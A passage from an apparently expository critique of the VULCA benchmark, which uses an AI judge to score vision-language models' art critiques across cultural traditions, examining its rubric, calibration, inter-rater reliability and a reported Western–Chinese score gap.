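| 3. Symbolism | Unity of poetry and painting | Iconography |
| 4. Historical context | Dynastic style | Artist's biography |
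| 5. Philosophical aesthetics | *Qiyun shengdong* (spirit resonance) | The sublime |

In the paper's example, a model describes a Yuan dynasty landscape as misty mountains in ink wash of varying tones, which covers only the first two levels. An expert adds that the pine symbolises a scholar's integrity (level 3), that the composition follows the dry-brush tradition of the painter Ni Zan (level 4), and that the empty space reflects a Daoist idea of emptiness (level 5).

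The companion paper *VULCA-Bench* (2026) explains that the levels adapt a method the art historian Erwin Panofsky published in 1939. Panofsky distinguished three tasks: recognising forms, identifying conventional themes and symbols, and interpreting their deeper cultural meaning. For the items, the researchers drew on each tradition's own theory, such as Xie He's Six Principles for Chinese painting and *rasa*, the Indian theory of aesthetic emotions. They then tagged a sample of expert critiques to find recurring themes.

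This gives the judge far more local knowledge than the JuICE taxonomy's general instruction to look for wrong connotations. But the five levels come from a method for interpreting Western art, and VULCA applies them to all six traditions.

There are 165 items, including 30 each for Chinese and Indian art and 25 each for Western and Korean art. The paper calls them dimensions, but they are closer to checklist items.

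### The five scores

The judge scores each critique from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

- coverage, or how many of the five levels it addresses
- alignment, or how well it fits the particular culture
- depth, or how well it interprets levels 3 to 5
- accuracy, or whether its facts are right
- quality, or whether it is coherent.

The overall score is the plain average, which can hide a factual error. A critique that scores 4 for coverage, alignment and depth, 5 for quality and 2 for accuracy still averages 3.8. In an earlier version of the paper, 182 of 4,406 critiques scored above 4 for quality and below 3 for accuracy. Separate scores make these critiques easy to find.

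VULCA also calculates four automatic measures, which show why a list of cultural terms can't replace a judge. One measures depth by searching for keywords from each level:

keyword depth = sum of the level numbers found / 15

A critique that covers only levels 1 and 2 scores 3/15, or 0.2. One model called the composition of a Shen Zhou painting "reasonable", its brushwork "exquisite" and its artistic conception "profound", and mentioned the Ming dynasty. If the keyword lists include those terms, this generic praise covers levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 and scores 12/15, or 0.8. The four automatic measures correlated with human scores at only 0.27 to 0.53.

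### The expert's critique as a reference

For each artwork, the judge also receives an expert's critique, about 300 words long in English. This helps it check symbolism and history that it may not know. However, the inputs listed in the earlier version don't include the picture. If a model mentions a pine that isn't there, the judge can catch the mistake only by comparing the claim with the expert's text, which may not describe the trees.

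Giving the judge the expert's text as a reference seems to have had little effect on the scores. When the judge scored 152 critiques with and without it, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91, and the average changed by less than 0.05 points after calibration. The text may have added little to what the judge had already learned in training, or the judge may have made little use of it.

BERTScore, a much simpler method, did at least as well as the judge on one measure, correlation with human scores. It uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in two texts. When it compared critiques with the experts' versions, its correlation was 0.81, while the judge's was 0.76. Yu and colleagues point out that BERTScore needs a reference, gives no separate scores for each dimension, and that stock phrases can easily inflate its scores. These are good reasons to prefer the judge for diagnosing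 a weak critique, but they don't make the judge's overall score more accurate.

### Eight candidate judges

Yu and colleagues tried eight models before choosing Claude Opus 4.5. Their average scores differed by more than a point on the five-point scale:

| Judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.31 |
| GPT-5 | 4.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.76 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.76 |
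| GPT-5-mini | 3.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.42 |

The researchers also considered averaging two judges, but agreement between the pairs they tested ranged from −0.50 to 0.12, far below their threshold of 0.6. They attribute this to judges using the scale differently. That can't be the whole explanation for a negative value. With two judges and many critiques, their measure is approximately

agreement = 2c / (v₁ + v₂ + d²)

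where c is the covariance between the judges' scores, v₁ and v₂ are the variances, and d is the difference between the judges' averages. If one judge is much harsher, d grows and agreement moves towards zero, but it doesn't become negative. For that, c must be negative, which means that critiques scoring above average with one judge tended to score below average with the other.

Calibration can't fix this kind of disagreement, because it never reverses a judge's ranking.

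The value of −0.50 comes from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, whose average scores are also puzzling. GPT-5 had the higher average in the table above, but when the two models scored 150 critiques in the earlier version, GPT-5 averaged 3.05 and Opus 3.80. The two tests may have used different critiques or prompts, or one of them may contain an error.

Relying on one judge avoids averaging incompatible scores, but it doesn't establish which judge was right. The choice of Opus has some support from another model, Qwen3-VL, which gave the same ranking of the five vision-language models that both judged. Yu and colleagues also cite Opus's stable rankings, its lack of preference for its own critiques, and the consistent direction of the cultural gap. The last reason is a problem because they also use Opus to measure that gap.

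### A small gain from calibration

Six experts scored a separate set of 450 critiques, with two independent ratings for each. The researchers used 298 critiques to fit the judge's scores to the human ones and kept 152 for testing. The latest version of the paper uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and reports that calibration cut the average error by 1.7%, from 0.454 to 0.446. An improvement of 0.008 has no practical value on a scale from 1 to 5.

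The earlier version used isotonic regression, which can follow the data more closely. It cut the error by 47.6% on the critiques used to fit it but by only 5.2% on the test set, a clear sign of overfitting. Errors rose from 0.534 to 0.552 on accuracy and by about 6.5% for critiques of Islamic and Indian art, though there were few test examples for these traditions (18 for Islamic art).

A single calibration curve for all six traditions also can't correct a cultural bias. If the judge gives a Chinese critique a 3 when it deserves a 4, and correctly gives a Western critique a 3, calibration will move both scores by the same amount.

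### When experts disagree about meaning

In the earlier version, agreement between the human experts was 0.52 on surface dimensions (levels 1 and 2) and 0.35 on those that need cultural interpretation (levels 3 to 5), where 1 is perfect agreement. Scores on the interpretive dimensions therefore depend heavily on who gives them, and a model that gets a 3 for depth from one qualified reader might well get a 4 from another.

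A rough calculation shows how many experts a dependable score would need. If r is the reliability of one expert's score, the reliability of an average over k experts is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If we treat the agreement figures as values of r, the average of two experts' scores has a reliability of 0.68 on surface dimensions but only 0.52 on interpretive ones. Reaching 0.8 would take four experts for the surface dimensions and eight for the interpretive ones.

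Even eight experts would help only if their scores differed mostly because of noise, rather than because they disagreed about how to read the painting. For interpretive dimensions, a developer should report how far apart the experts' scores were and not treat small differences between models as real.

The same caution applies to the ranking of the 15 models. In the earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 4.02, Qwen3-VL-235B second with 3.99 and DeepSeek-VL2 last with 3.24. The gap between first and last may well be real, but the order of the top two means very little.

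A developer couldn't use the separate dimension scores to explain this ranking either. Thirteen of the 15 models scored within 0.01 of 4.50 for coverage. Qwen3-VL-Flash had the highest average across the five dimensions, at 4.51, but its final score of 3.53 put it ninth. Calibration can reorder averages slightly because it is nonlinear, but a drop from first to ninth suggests that the two sets of scores came from different calculations.

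### Western and Chinese art

In the latest version, critiques of Western art score an average of 0.39 points higher than critiques of Chinese art (d = −0.74). The d value is the difference divided by the standard deviation, and it is negative because the researchers subtract the Western average from the Chinese one. The earlier version reported an overall gap of 0.17, with the largest difference, also 0.39, on accuracy.

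At least three things could cause such a gap. The models may write worse critiques of Chinese art, perhaps because they learned less about it. The judge may undervalue good critiques of Chinese art. Or the rubric may be harder to satisfy for Chinese art, since it lists 30 items, compared with 25 for Western art. A critique that covers 20 items covers 80% of the Western list but only 67% of the Chinese one. Among the level 5 items, "unity of heaven and humanity" for Chinese art also seems harder to discuss well than "artistic value" for Western art.

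Yu and colleagues say that a pilot with the culture labels removed rules out judge bias. The pilot had 50 critiques, all written by GPT-4o, and removed only the tag naming the culture. The text still showed which tradition it was about. For example, a judge could infer that a critique was about Chinese art from its discussion of Ni Zan, literati painting and Daoist emptiness. The pilot can show that the tag itself has little effect, but a judge could still be biased against the art or the concepts critics use to discuss it.

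The pilot also had only 50 critiques. Dividing the reported gap by d gives a standard deviation of about 0.53. If the critiques were split evenly between the two traditions, the gap would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points, not much less than the gap itself. Scoring the same critiques with and without the tag would estimate the tag's effect more precisely, but still wouldn't measure any bias triggered by the text. And GPT-4o isn't typical, since its gap of 0.52 was the largest of the 15 models in the earlier version.

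The choice of judge is also a problem, because the researchers picked Opus partly for the consistent direction of the gap in its scores, and then reported that gap. On the 150 critiques that both judges scored, Opus favoured Western art by 0.21 points. GPT-5 gave both traditions an average of 3.02, with a difference of 0.01 or less. Yu and colleagues say this does not contradict Opus, but they might have reported no gap if they had chosen GPT-5.

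The earlier version also cites the equal scores for Opus's own critiques of Chinese and Western art as support for using Opus as the judge. Opus awarded those scores itself, and they rate its writing, not its judging. A model can write equally well about two traditions and still score other writers unfairly.

The scores provide some evidence against a simple judge bias. With Opus as the judge, 11 of the 15 models scored higher on Western art, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.20 points higher on Chinese art. That would be surprising if Opus marked down every critique of Chinese art by a large amount. Opus could still have marked each one down by a smaller amount, with real differences between the models accounting for the rest.

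The human scores offer a better test. Experts scored 99 critiques of Chinese art and 97 of Western art, so the researchers could calculate

judge bias = (judge's Western average − judge's Chinese average) − (experts' Western average − experts' Chinese average)

If the experts' scores show the same gap as the judge's, the result will be close to zero. If the errors are as large as reported, this sample should usually be large enough to detect a bias of about a quarter of a point. The experts may have biases too, so the researchers should also report the result separately for each expert.
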